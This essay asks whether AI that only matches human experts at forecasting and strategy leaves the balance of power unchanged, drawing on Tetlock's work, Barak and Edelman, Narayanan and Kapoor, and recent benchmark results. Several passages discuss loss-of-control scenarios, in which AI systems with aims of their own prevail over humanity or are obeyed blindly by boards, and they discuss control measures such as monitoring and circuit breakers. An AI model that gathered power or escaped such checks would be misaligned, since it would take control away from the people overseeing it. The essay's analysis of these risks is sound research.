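# Whether shared incompetence in adversarial domains preserves the existing balance of power

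## The argument that shared incompetence protects the status quo

Some sceptics of AI danger argue that nobody predicts or strategizes reliably in war, politics or business rivalry, so an AI system that is only as good as the human experts would gain little from its skill. Suppose two container-shipping lines compete on the same routes. Each has to order ships years before it needs them, and whether an order is profitable depends largely on how many ships the other line is secretly ordering. Each line's strategy department guesses the rival's next move correctly about one time in three, and both lines have a record of buying at the top of the market. One line then replaces its strategists with an AI system that also guesses correctly one time in three. The rival has no obvious reason to worry, because the AI system misjudges the market as often as the people did, and market shares should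 stay much the same, apart from luck.

Shipping of this kind is an adversarial domain, like war, diplomacy and computer security, because opponents with conflicting aims observe, deceive and adapt to one another. It is also an unverifiable domain, meaning that nobody can quickly check whether a decision was good. An order for twelve ships may look foolish for four years and inspired in the fifth. The two features often occur together, but not always. Chess has an opponent but produces a clear result within hours, and a forecast of sea level in 2100 has no opponent but can't be checked within the lifetimes of most people who might want to check it.

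Both lines are in a state of shared incompetence, meaning that every side, human or AI, predicts and strategizes unreliably. The AI system and the strategists it replaced have skill parity, meaning that their judgement is equally good per decision on average. They may still differ in what a decision costs, how fast it comes and how many decisions a firm can make. The balance of power is how the ability to get one's way against opposition is currently distributed, here between the two lines. A decisive advantage is a lead so large that the other parties together could not stop its holder, which is much more than a few points of market share.

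In steps, the argument runs:

1. Human experts do badly in adversarial and unverifiable domains.
2. AI will match them there, but will not far exceed them.
3. Equal skill gives no decisive advantage.
4. So the balance of power stays as it is.

Step 3 rules out only a decisive advantage, so it does not support step 4's claim that nothing will change. A firm can gain ground for years without becoming unstoppable.

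This argument is a reconstruction, and none of the writers below asserts all four steps. Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022), come closest. They accept step 1 for long-range decisions, replace step 2 with something stronger, and accept a version of step 3 in which people have their own AI tools. They do not accept step 4 in general, since they expect people to use AI for war and manipulation. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), accept step 2 for forecasting and persuasion. They would probably object to the word "badly" in step 1, because they think trained people already do about as well at these tasks as anyone could. They do not accept step 4, since rising inequality and concentration of power are among the risks they take most seriously. Katja Grace, in *Counterarguments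 to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), collects support for steps 2 and 3 as possible holes in the case for catastrophe, but does not believe all of it. Joel Brenner, in *Myth of the AI Oracle* (2026), defends something like step 2 for intelligence agencies. He argues that limits in the data and in the way AI reasons will keep it from solving the problem of surprise.

### Why better minds might not make better strategists

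Barak and Edelman argue against the "loss of control" scenario, in which AI systems with aims of their own prevail over humanity. They first sort work by how soon someone can judge it. Software, a scientific paper or a bridge design serves a short-term goal, because a competent person can evaluate it as soon as it exists. A bridge has to last, but engineers can test the design before anyone builds it. The strategy of a company or a country serves a long-term goal, because nobody can assess it with confidence until someone has carried it out. They also count the complexity of the plan and the number of people it involves, so "long-term" means something close to unverifiable in advance and involving many other agents.

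Barak and Edelman's central claim is that superior information processing brings diminishing returns as the horizon lengthens. In weather forecasting, heavy computation beats rules of thumb by a wide margin over a few days. Over longer periods, the error of even the best forecast grows until it levels off at the error of a simple heuristic, such as the seasonal average. Barak and Edelman expect the same of economies and rivalries, which involve many people who are themselves hard to predict. They borrow advice from Philip Tetlock, the psychologist known for his work on superforecasters (people with a measured record of forecasting world events better than nearly everyone else). Tetlock advises skipping the questions that a rule of thumb can settle and the ones that nothing can settle, and spending effort on those in between.

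More precise measurements bring diminishing returns in how far ahead a forecaster can see. Suppose that small errors in what a forecaster knows about a system double every month. Measurements a thousand times more precise then add about ten months of useful foresight, since ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024. Measurements a million times more precise add only about twenty. Barak and Edelman claim only that societies share this sensitivity to small differences at the start, not that they are chaotic in the strict mathematical sense.

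Barak and Edelman assume, for the sake of argument, a system that far outperforms every living human across many fields, and they accept that someone might build an AI system able to carry out plans over years. But they deny that this superiority would help much in strategy. Their claim is stronger than skill parity, which is the claim that the AI system judges no better than the experts. They hold that it may think far better than the experts and still do about as well, because the limit lies in the world and not in the strategist. If they are right, the sceptic's argument holds however much AI improves. Otherwise, it depends on AI never getting much better than people at this kind of judgement, which is a less safe assumption than it was in 2022.

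Barak and Edelman compare two ways of using AI to run a company. An AI adviser simulates the effects of a decision and recommends it with a reason that people can follow, for instance that selling a product at a loss will raise market share. People decide, and then watch whether the share rises. An AI chief executive picks a whole strategy that has no such short justification, so its users would have to follow it blindly. The nearest analogy is a chess engine that sacrifices its queen, where the only explanation is an enormous tree of moves and replies, and stopping halfway forfeits the benefit. They find good evidence that AI is useful for optimising once someone has set the direction, thinner evidence for AI advisers on high-level strategy, and little or none for the chief executive. They cannot rule out a third possibility, an AI with a superhuman "gut feeling" that it cannot explain,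 but see nothing in the deep learning of their day to support it.

Their only data about people is a table of Swedish men's scores on the army's entrance exam by occupation, taken from a study by Dal Bó and colleagues. By their conversion, the average score is about 5 and the standard deviation is about 2 points.

| Occupation | Cognitive score | Standard deviations above average | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
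|---|---|---|---|
| Medical doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 640 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 | 530 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 | 568 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Parliamentarians | 6.4 | 0.7 | 802 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 | 679 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 | 675 |

According to this argument, if processing information quickly were the key to leading companies and countries, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scorers, about three standard deviations above the average. Leaders actually score much lower than that, below doctors, and often earn more than doctors do.

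This is weaker evidence than it looks. The table shows who got the jobs, not how much better a cleverer person would have done in them, and boards and voters choose leaders for many reasons besides intelligence. Barak and Edelman's partial answer is that companies pay chief executives so much that they would surely have noticed if cleverer ones did better. But among the chief executives, the score rises with the size of the firm, from 5.8 to 6.2 to 6.7, as we would expect if intelligence helped at the top, or at least helped people get there. Every figure in the table also lies within about one standard deviation of the others, so it is a leap to extrapolate from them to a system far outside the human range.

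Grace uses the same kind of evidence. People with an IQ of 130 apparently earn about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, which is an advantage but hardly domination. She also answers the objection that humans are too alike to show what intelligence can do. She replies that people differ a lot in skill, and the cleverest still do not run the world. In chess, about 2,000 points on the Elo rating scale separate the best players from the worst, which is within the range of guesses she found for the gap between an amateur and someone moving at random (400 to 2,800 points).

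The most important part of Barak and Edelman's essay, though, is their account of whom the AI would compete against. A long-term AI system would face people equipped with short-term AI, such as programs that write code, optimise designs and check other software for flaws, rather than people as they are now. They picture a contest between a firm with a human chief executive, AI engineers and AI advisers, and a firm made up entirely of AI. The second firm would dominate the market only if, in several key domains, AI with long-term goals were the only powerful kind, so that anyone relying on short-term systems fell badly behind.

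They give several reasons to doubt this. Engineers may be able to extract the useful parts of a long-term system without its goals. Checking an answer is usually easier than finding it, so a complicated system could justify its proposals to a simpler one. Training a system on distant rewards is also hard, because the chance of reaching the reward shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. If each step has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end, a sequence of 100 steps succeeds about 37% of the time and a sequence of 1,000 steps about once in 23,000 attempts, which leaves almost no successes to learn from. The argument about training has held up least well. When they wrote, reinforcement learning (training by reward) had achieved little outside games, but it is now a routine part of training large language models.

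Two readers raised objections in the comments under the essay. One pointed out that the burden of proof is uneven, because an AI system needs only one field in which deep planning gives it an advantage, while the essay's argument requires that there be none and supports this only with heuristics. The other disputed how the essay sorts jobs by time horizon. This reader noted that the mathematician Richard Hamilton sketched a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture when it was not obvious that it would help, and Grigori Perelman later turned it into a proof, whereas many companies think about the next quarter and many politicians about the next election. If so, the Swedish table compares occupations that differ in many ways but not reliably in time horizon.

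Whether returns to skill diminish also depends on what they are measured against. Grace's list of the kinds of task in which AI could go far beyond people starts with competitive ones. In a contest, the value of a performance depends on whether it beats the opponent's, so extra skill stays useful as long as the opponent keeps competing. Ten more months of foresight may give a shipping line a large advantage over a rival without them, even though ten months is little in the span of history. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, part of an online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, goes much further and argues that even small intellectual advantages can turn into large practical ones and compound extremely fast. But compounding requires a steady advantage to start from, and Barak and Edelman dispute whether strategy offers one.

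### Whether people are already near the limit

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that some outcomes carry an "irreducible error", a part that is due to chance and that no forecaster can predict, as with the toss of a fair coin. They think human performance in many fields is already close to this limit. In one such field, forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, they predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans", especially when the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. They make the same prediction for another, persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

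The condition about self-interest matters because the persuasion tests that Narayanan and Kapoor discuss asked little of their subjects. The subjects either said whether they believed a claim, which required no sacrifice, or gave up a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do without prompting. Success in such a test is weak evidence that an AI system could talk a bank clerk into opening the vault. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that their predictions are hard to make precise, since it is unclear how much to allow for human weaknesses such as poor calibration (being 90% sure of things that happen 70% of the time) and limited patience. These allowances could make the prediction very hard to test. If an AI system persuades people simply because it never tires of the conversation, it is unclear whether the prediction has failed.

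Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect AI to surpass people in most real tasks as it has in chess, because few of those tasks reward fast sequential calculation, which people do very badly. Where one does, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build narrow automatic tools for the fast part and people keep control of the whole. In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they explain that the floor on forecasting error is not fixed. Better polls lower it, and AI may make human forecasters better too. They claim only that forecasting has a fairly simple computational structure, so well-trained teams with modest tools can come close to that floor.

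Scott Alexander, replying in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), saw no reason to think people were anywhere near the limit of forecasting accuracy. Evolution on the African savanna never selected for a good Brier score (the average squared gap between forecast probabilities and outcomes), so it would be odd if it had produced the best one possible. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that he had missed their premise, because by human ability they mean what people can do with their training, data and tools, not just what evolution gave them. That is a fair account of what they meant, but it doesn't show that teams with tools have reached the limit, which is what Alexander was questioning.

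*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a reply to the original essay, challenges that part of the argument with an example from biology. Human efforts to predict the structure of proteins levelled off at about 40% accuracy, and then the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90%. The earlier limit came from human ability rather than from speed or chance, although it had looked like a limit of the subject itself. The reply argues that people cannot tell how random the world is when their understanding of it is limited.

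The protein case is a good reason to distrust anyone who claims to know how much uncertainty is irreducible, but it is weaker evidence about rivalry. A rival shipping line tends to change its behavior to thwart a forecast, while a protein folds the same way whatever anyone predicts. In an adversarial domain, the opponent creates some of the uncertainty on purpose, and he can create more when he finds that the other side has begun to understand what he is doing.

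The disagreement is about how much room for improvement remains, and hardly anyone thinks there is none or that it is unlimited. *The Power of Intelligence* argues that some things, including the behaviour of a human brain, can be predicted only up to a limit, even with unbounded cognitive ability. Grace sorts tasks by their headroom. There is none in tic-tac-toe, which people already play perfectly, and very little in the design of forks, which are about 95% as good as they can be. There may also be little in chaotic systems, because no amount of skill can overcome the limit on prediction. Overall, she guesses that there is a lot of headroom in the fields that matter, though she does not find this obvious. *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, an Astral Codex Ten blog essay, reports that AI forecasters have come close to the best people. It gives odds of about 70 to 30 that they will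 go far beyond them, but expects the practical gain to be modest.

### Intelligence and power

Narayanan and Kapoor base this prediction on a focus on power rather than intelligence. They argue that intelligence has no clear definition as a single scale, especially across species, and that the real concern should be power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. By that measure, knowledge, tools and technology have made people today superintelligent compared with their distant ancestors, even though their bodies and brains are nearly the same.

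The fear of AI then has two steps. Rising capability gives AI systems power, and power in the wrong hands, or in no one's hands, leads to a loss of control. People who expect superintelligence tend to give up on preventing the first step and concentrate on giving powerful systems the right aims. Narayanan and Kapoor try to prevent the first step by keeping capable systems from having much power. They list methods already used in other kinds of engineering: granting a program only the access its task requires, monitoring what it does, and installing circuit breakers that stop it when it crosses a set threshold.

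Grace supports the distinction by comparing a Stone Age genius, who might struggle all day for a pot of water, with a person of average gifts in present-day America, who can have drinks sent from across the ocean. The second person's power comes from other people's accumulated discoveries and from a place in a society that shares them. Large achievements also depend on many people: the Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann's help. An AI system that can think but has no money, no legal rights, no allies and nobody's trust would start at a large disadvantage. But Grace suspects that AI systems would be better than people at absorbing what humanity knows and at coordinating with one another, and in that case they would have the advantage on the social account of power too.

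The gap between being clever and being powerful offers even less protection in the shipping case, because the shipping line that installs the AI strategist also gives it control of the budget and the order book, and the authority to be obeyed. Any organisation that delegates its decisions to an AI gives it power from the first day.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* disputes the distinction between intelligence and power, arguing that intelligence has always gone together with the ability to change one's surroundings. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel holds that conflating the two is a mistake because the most powerful people are not the cleverest. The paper replies that powerful people hire the cleverest. Intelligence would then be necessary for power though not sufficient, and AI systems can also hire.

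The reply's other objection is harder to answer. Narayanan and Kapoor deny that it is useful to call AI cleverer than a person working with AI. But if the human side is by definition "human plus AI", then every improvement in AI also counts as an improvement on the human side, and their claim is true whatever happens. In chess, Garry Kasparov took up "centaur" play, in which a person and a computer form a team, after losing to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997. He maintained until at least 2017 that such teams beat the strongest computer alone, but according to the reply, the human partner had stopped contributing around 2013. Barak and Edelman similarly say in a footnote that they know of no major tournament for human-and-engine teams since AlphaZero, the self-taught program, raised the standard of play, and they presume that the human would be superfluous.

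Both essays rely on comparing people who use AI with autonomous AI, and this is the weakest part of both. A person with an AI system can always do at least as well as the system alone by copying its answers, but that doesn't show that the person is making the decisions. Grace's version of the point is more careful. She expects people with tools to stay close to autonomous AI in large, unhurried tasks, where fetching the tool takes relatively little time, but expects autonomous systems to have a substantial advantage in rapidly changing strategic situations. Quite a lot of war and trading involves such situations.

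Other critics object to what the essay leaves out. Alexander and his colleagues expect AI to begin improving itself within two to ten years, after which, they say, any calculation about what it cannot do will no longer matter. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the bottlenecks to building and deploying powerful systems lie outside the systems, so a better technical design does not remove them. An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly complains that Narayanan and Kapoor only touch on the risks of scale. An employer once needed a person to decide on each qualified applicant it turned away, but AI does such things at a volume and speed that nobody had before. Skill parity concerns single decisions, so it does not address this worry.

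Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately exclude military AI from their analysis because it involves classified capabilities and dynamics that they think need separate study. Their essay therefore offers no support for claims about war, which is the first example most people give when they say that nobody can predict anything.

### Three balances of power

Step 4 refers to *the* balance of power, but the phrase might mean at least three balances, and each can shift while the others stay the same.

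The shipping lines illustrate the balance between firms, and the balance between states works in much the same way. Skill parity is most directly relevant to this kind of balance, since it compares two rivals of the same kind. Barak and Edelman describe a future that fits this account, with plenty of conflict, advanced technology on every side and no single system that dominates the rest. Some firms and countries could still benefit much more from AI than others in that future.

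A second balance, between attackers and defenders, can shift even if the first does not. If thieves who forge cargo-release papers and the security offices of both lines acquire the same good AI system, the lines may stay level with each other while both lose more cargo than before, or less. Narayanan and Kapoor are hopeful about this balance because defenders can use AI to find and fix flaws in their own systems before anyone else finds them. They cite Google's use of language models in fuzzing, which tests software by feeding it masses of odd inputs. Barak and Edelman hope that AI tools will help people write far more software whose security they can prove mathematically. Either hope may be right, but neither follows from equal skill, because two sides can be equally good at their tasks when one task is much easier.

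Barak and Edelman's real subject is the third balance, between human beings and AI systems. Suppose the second shipping line also replaces its strategists. Market shares stay the same, as the argument implies, but directors at both companies now approve orders they cannot judge, relying on systems whose aims they cannot inspect. Grace gives some reasons for calm, noting that AI systems do not own property or vote, that the proceeds of their work go to their owners, and that people who distrust them can decline to give them more. Barak and Edelman likewise doubt that savvy boards would trust an AI chief executive blindly. If boards did so anyway, competition between the two lines would look the same, so nobody could detect the problem by watching it.

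## How well human experts and AI systems predict and strategize

Step 1 of the sceptic's argument is that human experts do badly in adversarial and unverifiable domains. Much of this claim's reputation comes from the work of Philip Tetlock, who spent almost twenty years asking economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists to predict political and economic events, and then checking what happened. *Forecasting tournaments* (2014) reports a final count of about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts. Tetlock published the results in his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005).

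The usual question offered three outcomes, such as whether a country's GDP growth would be below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25% (Collins, *Expert Political Judgment*). The expert divided ten points among the outcomes according to how likely each seemed. Someone who knows nothing about the country can give each outcome a third of the points, which is roughly what people mean when they compare Tetlock's experts to a chimpanzee throwing darts.

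In the lead essay of Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011), Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner reported that the average expert was only slightly more accurate than random guessing, and slightly less accurate than a simple rule that always predicted more of the same. Formal statistical models beat all the experts. Accuracy also varied with how the experts thought. Those Tetlock called hedgehogs, who applied one big idea to everything and often called things certain or impossible, did worse than chance. The foxes, who drew on many sources and were comfortable saying "maybe", narrowly beat chance and sometimes the simple rule. The two groups did not differ in qualifications or access to classified information.

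Gardner and Tetlock concluded that in politics and economics, extra knowledge stops improving forecasts at about the level of an attentive reader of *The Economist*. This resembles Barak and Edelman's claim about diminishing returns, but Gardner and Tetlock's finding concerns doctorates and professorships, and leaves open whether better methods of thinking would improve forecasts further.

Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) write in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* that reviewers eager to expose false expertise exaggerated how poorly the experts did in Tetlock's earlier study. Specialists did struggle to outperform people from other fields, and they had trouble beating simple extrapolation on changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators. But the study did not show that their forecasts were no better than random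 ones. It also did not show that forecasting more than five years ahead is futile, because Tetlock had not yet collected the data to test that.

A forecasting rule that always predicts no change is harder to beat than it sounds. Most governments survive most years, so always predicting survival will usually be right, although it will miss every revolution. An expert who warns of revolutions too often will be less accurate than the rule on average, but may still be more useful to someone who needs the warning.

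### Long horizons and rare events

Accuracy in the original study fell as events became more distant, and it fell faster for some regions and subjects than for others. To test much longer horizons, Tetlock and colleagues returned to questions he had asked in 1988 and 1997 that nobody could fully score until 2022. Experts had estimated how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years, and the 1997 group had also estimated how likely borders were to change. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear proliferation but not on borders. Accuracy declined faster on topics where specialists had no advantage even in the short run.

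This is limited evidence that people can forecast events 25 years ahead. Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a reasonable chance of success, and they acknowledge small samples, a crude measure of expertise and a rushed schedule. They also rescored the forecasts and found that the experts' advantage would have been larger if Iran had obtained the bomb before 2022, and would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war.

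Forecasts of rare events are also hard to check, because hardly any record is long enough to settle who was right. Suppose one analyst puts the chance of war between two countries at 1% a year and another puts it at 3%. If the years are independent, the chance of at least one war in T years is 1 − (1 − p)^T, where p is the yearly chance. Over a century, the first estimate implies a 63% chance of war and the second implies 95%. But twenty years of peace would have a probability of 82% under the first estimate and 54% under the second, so they would favour the first by only about three to two. The peace would have to last almost 150 years to favour the first estimate by twenty to one.

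Over shorter horizons some people forecast rather well. From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran a tournament in which five teams and a control group answered hundreds of questions, generally about events between a month and a year away. One question, cited in AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, was whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill at least one person in 2013. The organisers chose questions for which a reasonable probability estimate lay between 10% and 90%, so that nobody could win by predicting the obvious. The Good Judgment Project, run by Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won, and its best participants were the original superforecasters. Mellers and colleagues found, according to a 2026 Hindustan Times report on AI forecasting, that superforecasters could separate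 events that would happen from those that would not as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead, an advantage of eight months that would matter a great deal to a navy ordering ships.

Professional analysts have also done better than the chimpanzee comparison suggests. David Mandel and Alan Barnes, in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (2014), scored 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports and found that the analysts were well calibrated, erring mainly toward too little confidence. Analysts have some freedom to leave out questions that nobody could answer, so these forecasts may have been easier to get right than Tetlock's. Still, the analysts made them as part of their ordinary work, about foreign governments with reasons to hide their plans.

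In war, the strongest case for human skill is in tactics. Stephen Biddle argued in *Military Power* (2004) that how an army uses its forces (taking cover, spreading out, suppressing enemy fire, combining infantry with armour and artillery) explains the outcomes of battles better than troop numbers or weapon quality. Battle is highly adversarial, but a company that crosses open ground in daylight learns within hours whether that was a mistake, and armies can teach the lesson to other companies. People can therefore develop expertise against an opponent, but it is harder when feedback is also slow and ambiguous.

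### Betts on strategy

An army can win battles and still fail to get the political result its government wanted. In *Is Strategy an Illusion?*, Betts (2000) asks whether anyone can reliably use force to get the political result they want. He defines strategy as "a plan for using military means to achieve political ends", sets out ten critiques of the idea that such plans can work, and answers each. Betts later updated the article for a book. Walling (2015) summarises the argument in a review essay of the same title.

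According to some of the critiques, leaders cannot predict the political result of using force. A war has more interacting variables than a mind can hold, and some are nonlinear, so small causes can have large effects. According to other critiques, leaders' psychology and culture may blind them to their own motives. Large organisations bring "goal displacement", in which an army's standard procedures become an end in themselves. In a democracy, competing groups make it hard to settle on a coherent policy, and compromise tends to produce half-measures. On half-measures, Betts cites a remark by Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war, that a short jump is easier than a long one but nobody crosses a wide ditch by jumping halfway. Any plan also meets friction, the many small things that go wrong in carrying it out, and an enemy who responds to it.

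Betts answers that each critique is only partly right and that none of them proves strategy impossible. He still rates the prospects of carrying out any particular strategy successfully as weak at best, and he describes the conditions in which strategy can work. According to Walling, Betts wants governments to fight only when the stakes are extraordinarily high and there is good evidence of a reasonable chance of success. Betts also wants them to keep the plan simple, because fewer parts produce less friction, and to concentrate enough force to win decisively and preferably quickly. Walling objects that some middling threats call for limited force, such as drone strikes.

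Better thinking would help with only some of the problems on this list. An AI adviser might keep track of more variables than a general staff can, and might notice that a minister's stated aim is not his real one. It would not stop a legislature from compromising or the enemy from responding. How much it would help with the organisational problems depends on how much of the organisation it runs.

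Step 1 therefore covers fewer cases than the argument needs. It holds for horizons of many years, for rare events, and for attempts to steer a whole war or rivalry to a chosen end, but it is false, or at least badly overstated, for tactics and for political questions that resolve within a year. Much of competition consists of these easier decisions, and a country or firm that was reliably better at them would gain some advantage even if its grand strategy remained as poor as everyone else's.

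### How researchers score AI forecasters

Step 2, the claim that AI will match human experts but not far exceed them, has become much easier to test since researchers began giving people and AI systems the same questions. The usual measure is the Brier score. A forecaster who gives an event probability p scores (1 − p)² if it happens and p² if it doesn't. The Brier score is the average over all questions, and lower is better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

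The formula rewards honesty and also has a place for luck. If the true chance of an event is q, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster can reduce the term (p − q)² to zero by forecasting exactly q. The remainder, q(1 − q), is the irreducible error that Narayanan and Kapoor mean. It equals 0.25 for a fair coin and 0.09 for an event with a 90% chance. Nobody observes q, so we can't tell how much of a score of 0.08 on real questions came from bad judgement and how much from chance.

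ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, uses two kinds of question. Software generates the "dataset" questions from records such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed conflict. The "market" questions come from forecasting platforms and prediction markets, and more often concern one-off events. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for current information, filters out what is stale or irrelevant, and collects forecasts from several language models. Another model then reads their reasoning and gives a final probability.

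The Institute tested the hypothesis that Cassi's system and the superforecasters are equally accurate, and obtained a p-value of 0.41. If they were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large in the same direction about 41% of the time. The p-values for the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. These results don't prove equality, because a test on few questions can easily miss a real difference. On market questions alone, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast, which the Institute describes as a first. AI systems had already caught up in May on dataset questions, where looking up a lot of data and working out base rates probably helps them.

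The superforecasters in this comparison last made forecasts in July 2024. The Institute uses statistical extrapolation to estimate how they would have done on later questions, and acknowledges that this becomes less reliable with time. It scheduled a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Until its results are available, the claim of parity on ForecastBench depends on the 2024 round.

### The dispute over parity

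Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) objects strongly to the comparison. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but its complaints are specific. The people in the 2024 round worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally discuss questions in teams and revise their answers as news arrives. In the Good Judgment Project's randomised trials, teams beat individuals. Good Judgment also thinks that many of the "market" questions, such as whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo, are too easy to settle from a database and are not what decision-makers need to know.

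Good Judgment also complains that the AI systems may be copying market prices. ForecastBench shows participants the market's price for each market question, and the forecasts of GPT-4.5, an older model, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. Good Judgment cites a *Financial Times* test on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system did as well as the market and its output stated that it had relied heavily on market-based trackers. Before the September 2025 cut, superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI system had been below 90%. The superforecasters were right, but a correct forecast of 100% rather than 92% improves the Brier score on that question by only 0.0064, so it would take many such forecasts to establish a real advantage.

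In August, the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026) took up the copying problem in *The Copier Line*, testing whether any of the 527 ForecastBench entries with enough resolved market questions had improved on the market price. Dominus found that 442 did significantly worse and none did significantly better after a correction for multiple tests. The correction is needed because hundreds of tests will produce some winners by luck. About 90 entries were close enough to the market that they might have had no real advantage or disadvantage, and without the correction, luck alone should make about two of them look significantly better. Two did: Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median. Dominus still takes them seriously because other people had singled out both before the analysis began, and their uncorrected p-values are 0.004 and 0.017.

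The test is harder than that summary suggests. ForecastBench compares each forecast with the market price on the day the forecast is due, but the price in the question is ten days older and somewhat less accurate (a Brier score of 0.084 against 0.077). An entry could therefore fail the test and still have improved on the price it was given. This hardly matters for most of the AI systems, which were not close to passing. On a scale where a perfect forecaster scores 100 and someone who always says 50% scores 50, the benchmark's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Copying the price unchanged would have scored about 70.9.

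This only slightly weakens the claim of parity, because the superforecasters saw the prices too, and one of them wrote that the market's 36% seemed about right. It casts more doubt on the idea that either party predicts much better than the crowd. The best people and the best AI system both seem to improve only slightly on the market, if at all. "Incompetence" is an odd word for this, however, since the market is already fairly accurate, partly because half of the questions have prices within five percentage points of 0 or 100%.

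Contests with living human opponents avoid the problem of the frozen baseline. The forecasting platform Metaculus pays a team of professional forecasters, the Pros, to answer the same questions as AI systems that outside developers enter as "bots". In February 2026 Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would overtake the Pros by the middle of 2027. By the autumn they were almost level. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the scores of the bot team against the Pros, where zero would mean a tie and a negative number means that the Pros did better:

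| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros | Pros significantly ahead? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

Wilson's report on the spring season was titled *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, and the summer gap was not statistically significant (p = 0.935). Four of the ten Pros still beat every bot. A team of the ten best bots nearly tied with the Pros, but adding more bots made the team worse, and a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

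AI systems did better still in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest open to people and bots. The Hindustan Times reports that on 5 September 2026 an AI system won it for the first time, and others came second and fifth. Hundreds of entrants forecast things such as the price of Brent crude and whether an American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres. Jeffrey Liang, a man in Texas, built the winning bot alone and estimates that he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. However, the human entrants were not necessarily the world's best, and the contest covered only four months.

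In 2025, de Neufville wrote that language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he now thinks they are close. His change of mind makes his view useful evidence, but he has been working with Preseen, a company that sells AI forecasts, so he isn't neutral.

The first half of step 2 has thus come true for questions that resolve within months, and sooner than Metaculus expected. The second half, that AI will not go far beyond people, has much less support. Bots went from far behind the Pros to level with them in about a year, and nothing in the scores suggests that progress naturally stops at the human level. People, AI systems and markets are now similarly accurate, which is the best argument for a nearby limit, since this would happen if they were all approaching the irreducible error. But it would also happen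 if they were all relying on the same news and prices.

### Why forecasting is not strategy

Almost all of these results concern events that the forecaster cannot affect. A strategist has to choose an action, and so needs to know what will happen if the firm orders twelve ships and what will happen if it doesn't. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, which draws on conversations with people at the Forecasting Research Institute, describes two problems in predicting the effects of actions that AI has not yet solved.

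Conditional forecasting means estimating how likely an outcome is if something else happens. When the Institute tested this about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions, apparently because they did not fully grasp the concept. The experts consulted for the essay expected gradual improvement. They thought AI was still worse at conditional forecasting than top superforecasters, and would not guess how it compared with an average clever person. A new test was in preparation.

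The other problem would remain even if AI systems became excellent at conditional forecasts. Suppose that freight rates are high in half of all years, and that a shipping line's chance of making a profit depends on the rates and on whether it orders new ships:

| | High freight rates | Low freight rates |
|---|---|---|
| The line orders ships | 60% | 20% |
| The line does not order | 70% | 30% |

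Ordering ships lowers the line's chance of a profit from 70% to 60% when rates are high and from 30% to 20% when they are low. But the line, like its rivals, is optimistic when rates are high, and it orders in 80% of the high years and only 20% of the low ones. Four out of five of the years in which it orders have high rates, so its chance of a profit in those years is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 20% = 52%. In the other years it is 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 30% = 38%. A perfectly accurate conditional forecast would therefore give the line a higher chance of a profit if it orders, but a board that ordered ships for that reason would lower its chance by ten points, whether rates were high or low.

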